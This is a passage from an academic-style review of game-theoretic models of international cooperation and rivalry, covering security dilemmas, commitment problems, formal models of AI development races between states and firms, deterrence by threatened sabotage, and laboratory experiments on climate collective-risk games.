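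Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building one but, as Jervis notes, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

Some weapons protect a state without alarming others. Fortresses, for example, cannot occupy foreign land. Nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate against cities but are poor weapons against the other side's submarines, so neither side needs to match the other's total. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so one side's build-up threatens the other. Defences around cities may be the most alarming of all, though they look harmless, because a state whose people were safe from retaliation could attack without fear.

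Critics doubt that governments can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in interwar disarmament talks, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a broader objection from offensive realists, who think that states cannot reliably signal peaceful intentions through their military posture because an aggressor has every reason to copy the signal. Jervis concedes part of this point, noting that Hitler also built fortifications and that a peaceful state's intentions or leaders may later change.

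*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) challenges the assumption that a greater advantage for attack is always worse. In its model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They do best when defence is much stronger, because a small army then deters an invasion. When attack is much stronger, war is likely but tends to be short, and the winner no longer has a rival to arm against. One of the paper's examples is the unification of Japan after more than a century of civil war. States do worst between these extremes, where deterrence is expensive and wars are long. Bressler and his co-authors advise caution because governments have often expected quick victories and got years of attrition. The result also gives nuclear powers little reassurance, since neither could expect to eliminate the other and survive.

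AI seems to belong in the top row of Jervis's table. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe describes it as a general-purpose technology whose peaceful and military uses are hard to separate, and considers arms control especially difficult for such technologies. A rival who sees a new data centre cannot tell from outside whether it will be used for hospital software or cyberattacks, whereas closing a coal plant raises no such suspicion. The security dilemma therefore explains racing in AI better than it explains free riding on climate, though it may affect climate policy indirectly if a state fears depending on a rival for energy equipment.

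### Leadership and waiting

Some theorists think the world needs one state powerful enough to pay for public goods by itself. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. Britain could no longer keep its market open to other countries' goods and lend in a crisis, and the United States was not yet willing to do so.

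Olson had argued that a group's larger members bear a disproportionate share of the burden. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), he and Richard Zeckhauser applied this argument to military alliances. They found that in 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

In the ten-state example, the large state formed from four of the original states was a leader of this kind. Such a leader may not be benevolent. The political scientist John Conybeare argued that a dominant state may have the most to gain from exploiting weaker ones, and Joanne Gowa replied that concern for its reputation could restrain it. A single leader is also not strictly necessary, since several large states could share the burden if they could agree on how.

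Rivalry can stop a state from taking the lead. Suppose the state made of four now faces a rival made of three. Each unit it cuts still leaves it 0.5 better off, but also gives the rival 3. If it judges outcomes by subtracting more than a sixth of the rival's payoff from its own, it stops cutting. A concern for relative gains that is too weak to prevent restraint in the earlier game is enough to end leadership here, because only the leader makes cuts.

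If both large states could provide the good, each may wait for the other. Suppose the good is worth 4 to each state and whichever provides it must spend 3.5, so the provider gains 0.5 and the other gains 4. Each state loses 0.35 for every year of delay. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In one equilibrium, each state gives way at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and acting. A state that waits another year loses 0.35 for a chance of saving 3.5, so the chance that the other gives way must be about 10 percent a year. Because either state may give way first, the average wait is five years. Each state loses 1.75 on average from the delay, which cancels out what it could expect to save by waiting.

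If each state also subtracts a quarter of the other's payoff from its own, the average wait grows to more than eight years, because acting now also gives the rival a lead. The game has other equilibria in which one state gives way at once, but it doesn't determine which one, and each state would rather act second.

Dafoe describes an AI race as a war of attrition in which the two sides compete by accepting more risk of disaster rather than by waiting longer. He notes that real leaders may do worse than the theory predicts, because they may misunderstand the game, be overconfident or value winning for its own sake.

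### Promises when power is shifting

An agreement that suits both sides today may not suit them once one has grown stronger. Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on the gap between how benefits are currently divided and how power is distributed. When the gap is small, a state that fought could expect to end up with only about what it already has, so fighting is not worth the losses. A rapid change in power widens the gap.

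*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains preventive war as a commitment problem. When power is shifting between two states, they could in principle avoid war by adjusting how they divide what they dispute, but the rising state may be unable to commit to not demanding more later. This problem can arise even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose two states divide benefits of 100 now and another 100 in ten years. If they fight now, the winner will take all 200, and the war will cost each side 20. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war now, but only a 30 percent chance in ten years. If it fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 200, minus 20, which is 120. If it waits, its expected gain from fighting in ten years will be 30 percent of 100, minus 20, which is 10, and the rising state will offer it no more than that. Even if the rising state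 gave it all 100 now, the declining state would end up with only 110, so it fights.

Both states would do better than in a war if the declining state received 65 in each period. It would get 130 in total and the rising state 70, compared with 120 and 40 from war. But in ten years, the rising state would gain by cutting the other's share from 65 to 10, so even a sincere promise not to do so isn't credible today. The declining state also cannot credibly promise to leave its rival in peace while it is still strong, because it would lose its advantage by waiting.

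The same logic applies to agreements on restraint. A state that leads in AI but expects to be overtaken has a reason to use its lead before it signs a pause, because once it signs, it must expect its rival to demand better terms later. Jervis makes the broader point that leaders cannot bind their successors. Later withdrawals from climate treaties are an example.

However, this mechanism works only if the shift is large and the losses from conflict are small. If the declining state still had a 50 percent chance of winning in ten years, it could expect 30 from fighting then. A peaceful settlement could give it up to 130 in total, so it would not need to fight now. And if each side's losses from war were 80 instead of 20, as they might be between nuclear powers, fighting now would bring the declining state only 60, less than the 100 it could get peacefully. States lose much less from a race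 than from a war, so the fear of decline may still drive them to race even when it doesn't drive them to fight.

### When rivals have cooperated

The Cold War is the best-known evidence that enemies can agree to restrain themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, to restrict missile defences in 1972 and to eliminate a class of missiles in 1987. They did so while competing for influence around the world and preparing for war with each other.

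Jervis's theory helps explain how rivals can cooperate. He argues that cooperation is easiest when a state would lose little if the other cheated but a great deal if cooperation collapsed. By the 1970s, each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so modest cheating would not have been fatal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 protected this ability to retaliate by limiting the defences that might have let one side strike safely. Each side could also count many of the other's missiles by satellite.

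Concern about relative strength did not prevent agreement and sometimes became the subject of negotiations. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans offered 60. The Japanese spokesman said the ten-point difference would leave America able to attack. Each side cared about the ratio because of what it would allow the other to do, and a suitable ratio could in principle make both feel safe.

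Arms control had serious limits, though. The 1972 agreements capped missile launchers but not the warheads on them, and the superpowers kept adding warheads. Jervis observed that treaties banning offensive weapons were rare. Dafoe notes that governments still have not reduced the world's nuclear arsenal to the low hundreds, even though everyone agrees that nuclear war would be terrible. The rivalry had also created most of the danger that the treaties reduced. These cases show that great powers can cooperate, but not that rivalry made cooperation easier.

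Armstrong and Quah (2026), in *At the Brink?* (edited by Armstrong and Tiberghien), give a better example of rivalry supplying a public good. The United States had protected its industries since its founding, but in the 1950s it turned towards open trade, partly to counter the Soviet Union. In 1955 President Eisenhower urged the country to join a proposed Organization for Trade Cooperation, and the official statement warned that failure to join would cause dismay while the Soviet Union was increasing its economic efforts abroad. Congress never approved membership, but the United States went on to underwrite the trading system for decades. Rivalry helped persuade it to provide a public good for its friends in a system that excluded the Soviet Union, but a stable climate also requires the rival to act.

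Armstrong and Quah distinguish economic competition from security competition. In the first, a state gets ahead by investing in education, research and infrastructure, which can also benefit the rest of the world. In the second, it tries to hold its rivals back, for example through export controls on advanced chips.

Both have happened in clean energy. With heavy state support, Chinese manufacturers helped bring the price of solar panels down by about 90 percent during the 2010s, which benefited buyers everywhere. In the ten-state example, each state would gain from making a cut that cost it less than 1, so every state would make it without a treaty. Competition in manufacturing could therefore lead to cuts that negotiation could not. But states also want the factories at home. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent, which protected its carmakers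 and kept cheap electric cars from American buyers.

It is also hard to know how much of this progress is due to rivalry. A government may subsidise solar panels to create jobs, clean its air or import less oil, even without a rival. Armstrong and Quah themselves criticise the American subsidies for electric vehicles in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 as a retreat from free trade. The subsidies may still have helped the climate by making clean cars cheaper, so a policy can damage one public good while supplying another.

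They think the present contest between the United States and China is heading towards "epic fail" equilibria, their name for the bad outcomes of collective action problems such as the prisoner's dilemma and overfishing. They consider this worse than a zero-sum contest, in which at least one side wins. In their view, each power now accepts losses as long as the other is also disadvantaged.

The contrast they draw with zero-sum thinking is less sharp than it sounds. In the relative-gains example, two states that each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own both race and get 2 instead of 4. Each state acts sensibly by its own measure, but the result is an epic fail by their definition. Such competition could therefore begin with a concern for rank, as they partly acknowledge when they say that a zero-sum psychology may block cooperation. Their evidence, a selective history of trade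 policy that they describe as "idiosyncratic", cannot establish how much each motive contributes.

Armstrong and Quah look for a way out in the countries outside the rivalry, which have about 80 percent of the world's people. These countries could refuse to choose sides, keep following shared trade rules when the great powers break them, and create conditions in which each power helps the others by pursuing its own interests. Armstrong and Quah's example of such influence is Europe's preference for "de-risking" over "decoupling" from China. This changed how Western governments discussed trade with China, but it is much weaker evidence that smaller states could change what either great power does when it believes its security is at stake.

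## Models of an AI race between rivals

The games described so far treat racing as a single choice with a fixed payoff. Models built for AI break that choice down into how much safety a rival will give up for speed and whether it would slow down if it could see the other side doing the same. In some of these models self-interested rivals race, and in others they stop, mostly because the models differ in how bad they assume losing would be.

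### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

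A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and the team does not mind who wins when it is 0.

Suppose enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
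|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger because cutting safety hurts a team only if it would have won anyway, which is less likely with five teams than with two. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. With capabilities ranging up to 8, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 1.6 percent with five.

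Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every capability is public, teams take risks when the race is close, which happens more often than all of them being weak. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster, because if it took more care, the second team would benefit from taking a bigger risk to overtake it. Less enmity reduces the danger. Halving it cuts the risk of disaster between two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 percent.

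Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that total risk rises with the number of competitors, which in this model are firms choosing how much computing power to put into research. In the paper's main example, three racing firms take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. A research rule applied to all three firms would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. One firm adopting the slower pace alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

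*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes, with a probability that depends on the race's "decisiveness". In a race between two states, a side with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent of the time if it is 10.

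In the paper's main example, the finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge holds only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, where luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and close rivals who know they are close respond by taking much more care. Weak states also learn from public information that they are too far behind to bother racing.

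The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted of missiles that it did not have, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The Americans built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Better information might have prevented much of this. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 also gave the Americans information, but it made them speed up by showing them that the race was close. These cases illustrate the mechanism but do not test it, and not all of them fit well. The paper classes South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of a narrow gap with a capable leader, though South Africa was never close to the superpowers.

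Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the Americans became secretive and more willing to take risks. A government that wrongly believes the race is nearly over may therefore give up safety for very little gain.

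Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's carelessness, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each one's caution partly benefits the other. This is a free-riding problem like the one in climate policy.

### Keeping pace with safety

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, rivals choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Speed ranges from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady speed below 1.

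A disaster can occur only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, either stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because a firm above the threshold stays there until safety catches up.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. In one of the paper's examples, the gain from a firm's own progress is 2, the loss from its rival's progress is 1 and safety advances at a rate of 0.5. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 and they run no risk.

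The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, so joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, for each unit of current profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + *h*), where *h* is the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual one. The main theorem divides the possible values of *h* into three regions, with cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0:

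| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Either racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is the extra speed from racing (1/2) times the growth in profits when both firms advance (1). Below it, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they face no dilemma. The model includes only the firms' profits, however, so racing may still be worse for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they took others' losses into account.

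Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. At a hazard of 0.9, each would be 16 percent better off if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival has 0.10. If the leader stays at the threshold until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. That outcome is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 from racing throughout. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it means the leader will race if it is sure that the rival always will.

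The upper cutoff is the extra speed (1/2) times the gain from a firm's own progress (2). Above it, even a leader whose rival always races does better by slowing down for a while, so permanent racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. But if safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk.

Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain. Faster progress in safety also helps. If the threshold advanced at a speed of 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that kept pace with it would give up very little growth.

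The players in this model are firms that maximise profits. Fudenberg and Koh say only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, which favours pacing. But it may also care about relative gains, which favours racing. The model does not show which consideration would matter more.

### Hidden progress

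AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add this lag to their model of the race. With the lag, a firm that breaks the agreed pace can race undetected until it releases the first model it developed at the faster pace. By then it has a lead, which it keeps even if the other firm starts racing in response.

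Between the cutoffs, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. Under the paper's formula, pacing with a constant hazard of 0.9 can survive a lag of up to 0.61 units of time. One unit is long enough for a firm racing against a paused rival to multiply its profits about sevenfold. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough, and above the upper one, pacing can survive any lag. Firms between the cutoffs could benefit from committing to show their internal models to an outside evaluator.

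In this region, the threat to race forever after a breach supports pacing. The threat is credible in one sense, since racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But Barrett's doubt about such punishments in climate treaties seems to apply here too, because both firms might prefer to agree to slow down again.

The case for openness is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, because the two papers are about different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. The case for openness concerns whether firms can see each other speed up, which discourages them from doing so because a rival could respond. A single inspection could easily reveal both how capable a rival is and how fast it is moving.

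Faster detection can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop for good but do not know whether the other is a type that never will. With little trust in each other, they race until disaster strikes. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With a moderate amount, either outcome is possible, and faster detection means each firm loses less by waiting until it has seen the other stop. If both wait, neither stops early. Detection has to become faster still before stopping first is safe enough to be worthwhile.

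Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the problem of hidden progress to two states that have agreed to pause. In the paper's example, each state gets 2.5 from joint restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If getting caught leads to an open race, a state no longer gains by cheating once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. That level of monitoring removes the incentive to cheat, but a state that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

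The agreement becomes harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a state that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader then has less time to detect cheating, so it needs more intensive monitoring, and neither state will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. In the example, the pause becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out any pause.

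These dates depend on invented values for the cost of monitoring and for what each state wants, and on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In the same example, a follower that cheated from the first day and went undetected for three years would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts. If governments care only about the final result, a follower gains much less by cheating than it does in the game.

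### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when pure self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which is safe, or races, which improves its chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 0 if the winner takes all, and a catastrophe at −C, where C is the harm from losing control.

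Suppose the states are equally capable and luck plays only a small part. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the harm from losing control relative to the value of winning. This is below 0.5 once C is above about 1.6, so a state will join a moratorium if it thinks C is higher than that. If its rival is racing, it will pause only if it thinks C is above about 8.9.

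The thresholds depend on how much the winner gains over the loser and on how uncertain the technology is:

| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

The paper describes four strategic situations. When C is below the lower threshold, the states are in "Preemption" and both race. Between the thresholds, they are in "Trust", which is an assurance game. Above the higher threshold, they are in "Safe Harmony" and both pause, whatever each expects the other to do.

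The fourth situation, "Subversion", arises only when one state has a clear lead, and the danger comes from the weaker state. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it has no reason to race. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 19 percent by racing while the leader pauses. With the values in the table's first row, the laggard will race unless C is above about 3.9.

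In other models, a laggard may be more patient. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard will wait until it has caught up with the leader before deploying a dangerous technology, if the laggard is fairly weak or the two sides are only moderately hostile. *The IAEA Solution* proposes a self-enforcing pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return.

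Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent risk on their reading of surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. With a 5 percent risk, the lower threshold at parity would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing expert statements, polls of Americans and new safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it does not show how any government would weigh that concern against winning. The model also treats each state as a single player that chooses once, though they acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may care more about short-term advantage.

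### Whether racing is rational

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025) reconstructs the case for racing before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Advocates of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. They also believe that national security depends on who builds it first, and that a rival is racing or soon will be. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

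*Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* also concludes, through a formal argument, that rival states will race. This follows almost directly from its assumption that states in a geopolitical contest value relative capability over absolute safety, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who reasoned this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

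Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the advocates' view of the payoffs and revise it twice. Only the order of the numbers in each row is meant to matter:

| | Both refrain | Race alone | Refrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first revision reflects several separate dangers, including misuse of AGI, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical work on keeping AI under control addresses only some of these dangers, and racing leaves less time for that work. The revision makes a race less attractive, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It may also change the payoffs too little, because a state that races alone runs many of the same risks, yet the revision leaves its payoff at 4.

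The second revision removes the gain from racing against a restrained rival. But in the last row, a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the further benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should refrain whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

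*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, draws a more confident conclusion. Roussel and colleagues summarise it as arguing that a race would increase the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI so much that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. This holds only if a state would lose more from those dangers than it could gain by getting ahead.

Much of the dispute is about whether a lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be. An AI many generations ahead of a rival's might let one state dominate another, but a one-generation lead might not. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build, and a leader would have to overcome its rival's nuclear deterrent. The laggard could meanwhile steal the leader's models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres.

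The strongest reply is that AI could speed up AI research and turn a lead of months into a very large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but argue that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems. That weakens the case for racing but doesn't refute it, since a government could accept the argument and still fear a rival's success more than losing control.

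Several of the models depend on how much a government fears its rival's success. They can be compared by dividing how much worse defeat is than victory by how much worse catastrophe is than victory. Armstrong and colleagues call this ratio enmity, and it is 1 in their most dangerous cases. Rescaling the payoffs of Roussel and colleagues gives the same ratio. In the first row of their table, a state will join a moratorium if the ratio is below about 0.39 and will pause alone if it is below about 0.10.

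In Gan's chosen values, control over the future is worth four times as much as everything else that survival brings, which puts the ratio at 0.8. If control were worth only as much as everything else, the same formulas would give 1.15 for joint restraint and 0.8 for a secret advance, so cheating would be the worse choice even without monitoring. Gan says that the chosen values are not based on evidence.

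In most of these models, a government will therefore race if it sees defeat as nearly as bad as extinction. If it sees defeat as a serious but survivable setback, it will often stop as long as its rival does too. Doubts that the winner would gain a decisive lead matter because they make defeat less terrible. Whether a state that is willing to stop can do so safely depends on other assumptions, above all how quickly it would notice a rival's advance and whether it could still respond.

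Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to follow. But many advocates of racing believe something close to the claim that China will race whatever happens, and no model can show whether they are right.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

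In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could stop each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that came close to it. They called this "mutually assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort.

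The argument for deterrence by sabotage is that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival controls it, and that sabotage is cheaper and more reliable than trying to win a race. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try to pull ahead. The advocates value racing alone at 4 and joint restraint at 3. If sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a one-in-four chance of it lowers the expected value of racing alone to 3, the same as joint restraint.

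Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves further study but doubt that it could work for long. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers make progress without huge data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. Leading projects may also become so secure that sabotage and cyberattacks fail. That would leave only missiles, and a state that fired them because it wrongly suspected a secret training run could start a nuclear war. The threat also works only if leaders on both sides already believe that such a project would provoke an attack and roughly agree on the point at which it would.

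Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that states relying on deterrence might train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre a powerful adversary, which could encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control. On the other hand, even a few years of deterrence could give safety research time to advance, and an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war. They do not claim to know which risk is greater.

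The threat must also be credible. A state that could tolerate a rival's victory would be unlikely to risk a nuclear exchange to prevent it. The states most likely to carry out the threat are those that fear defeat most, and the race models imply that they are also the most tempted to build superintelligence themselves.

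## Laboratory games and survey experiments

Experiments with volunteers and voters can show whether people behave as these models predict.

### The collective-risk game

Much of the laboratory work on climate cooperation builds on a game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008. Six students start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they choose at the same time whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and then see what everyone gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, they keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all of it with a probability known from the start. The target is half of the group's starting money, so a fair share is €20 each.

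Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk:

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected payoff if nobody gives | Payoff if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, all ten groups failed to reach the target, which was sensible because students do better on average by giving nothing. At 50 percent, giving nothing and reaching the target pay the same on average. At 90 percent, reaching the target pays five times as much on average, but half the groups still failed. Those groups missed narrowly, so their members gave nearly as much as success required and still had a 90 percent chance of losing the rest of their money.

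At the highest risk, the game is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. If the other five have given €100, a player who gives the last €20 keeps €20, while one who gives nothing can expect to keep only €4 on average. But that €20 is wasted if the others fall short. The players could not talk to each other, and each could hope that someone else would make up a shortfall.

### Rich and poor players

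In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues adapted the game to unequal players. They kept the €120 target and set the risk at 50 percent, but a computer set everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In the equal version, each player contributed €2 a round. In the unequal version, three "rich" players contributed nothing and three "poor" players contributed €4 a round. This left the rich with €40 each and the poor with €28. The rich players' advantage represented the wealth that some countries built up by using more than their share of the atmosphere.

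In some groups, players could also announce twice how much they planned to give, without having to keep to it. The 240 students formed ten groups of each kind:

| | Groups that succeeded without pledges | Groups that succeeded with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With so few groups, the difference between five successes and two could easily be due to chance. The players' contributions are stronger evidence. If everyone gave €2 a round from the fourth round on, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14. A poor player could expect the same €14 from giving nothing, so the rich had to offer more. In successful groups they did so early, giving an average of €3.17 in the fourth round, compared with €2.06 in failing groups. By the end, rich and poor players in successful groups had each given about €20, while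 in failing groups the poor had given €18.17 and the rich €12.83.

Players' views of fairness also depended on whether they were rich or poor. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should contribute more, 90 percent of poor players agreed, compared with 62 percent of rich players.

Rich players in this game are still a poor stand-in for great powers. Olson's largest members can sometimes provide the good alone, but each rich player could give at most €28 of the €84 still missing. Rich players also could not threaten anyone, and they gained nothing by finishing ahead of each other.

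At the same risk, five of the equal groups succeeded, compared with one of Milinski's. The computer's early contributions may explain the difference. With €36 already in the account, a player who kept contributing until the group reached its target would finish with €20, whereas a player who gave up could expect only €17. If so, early action can make later cooperation more attractive, even when the players didn't choose that action themselves.

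### Known and uncertain thresholds

The students in these games knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett's theory predicts that cooperation will collapse when this threshold is uncertain, because the uncertainty restores the prisoner's dilemma. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this prediction with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

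In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips. In the other versions, after the students had made their choices, a spinning wheel picked the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), the loss (between €10 and €20) or both.

| What was uncertain | Average proposal | Chips pledged per group | Chips contributed per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
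| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

As the theory predicted, uncertainty about the loss did no harm, while uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions by about half. When students knew the threshold, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged. Many seem to have made high pledges to encourage the others to contribute.

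However, most students who did not know the threshold gave something, although the theory predicted they would give nothing. The most common choice was ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Cooperation was also fragile when everyone knew the threshold. Two of those groups failed, each because one student gave far less than promised.

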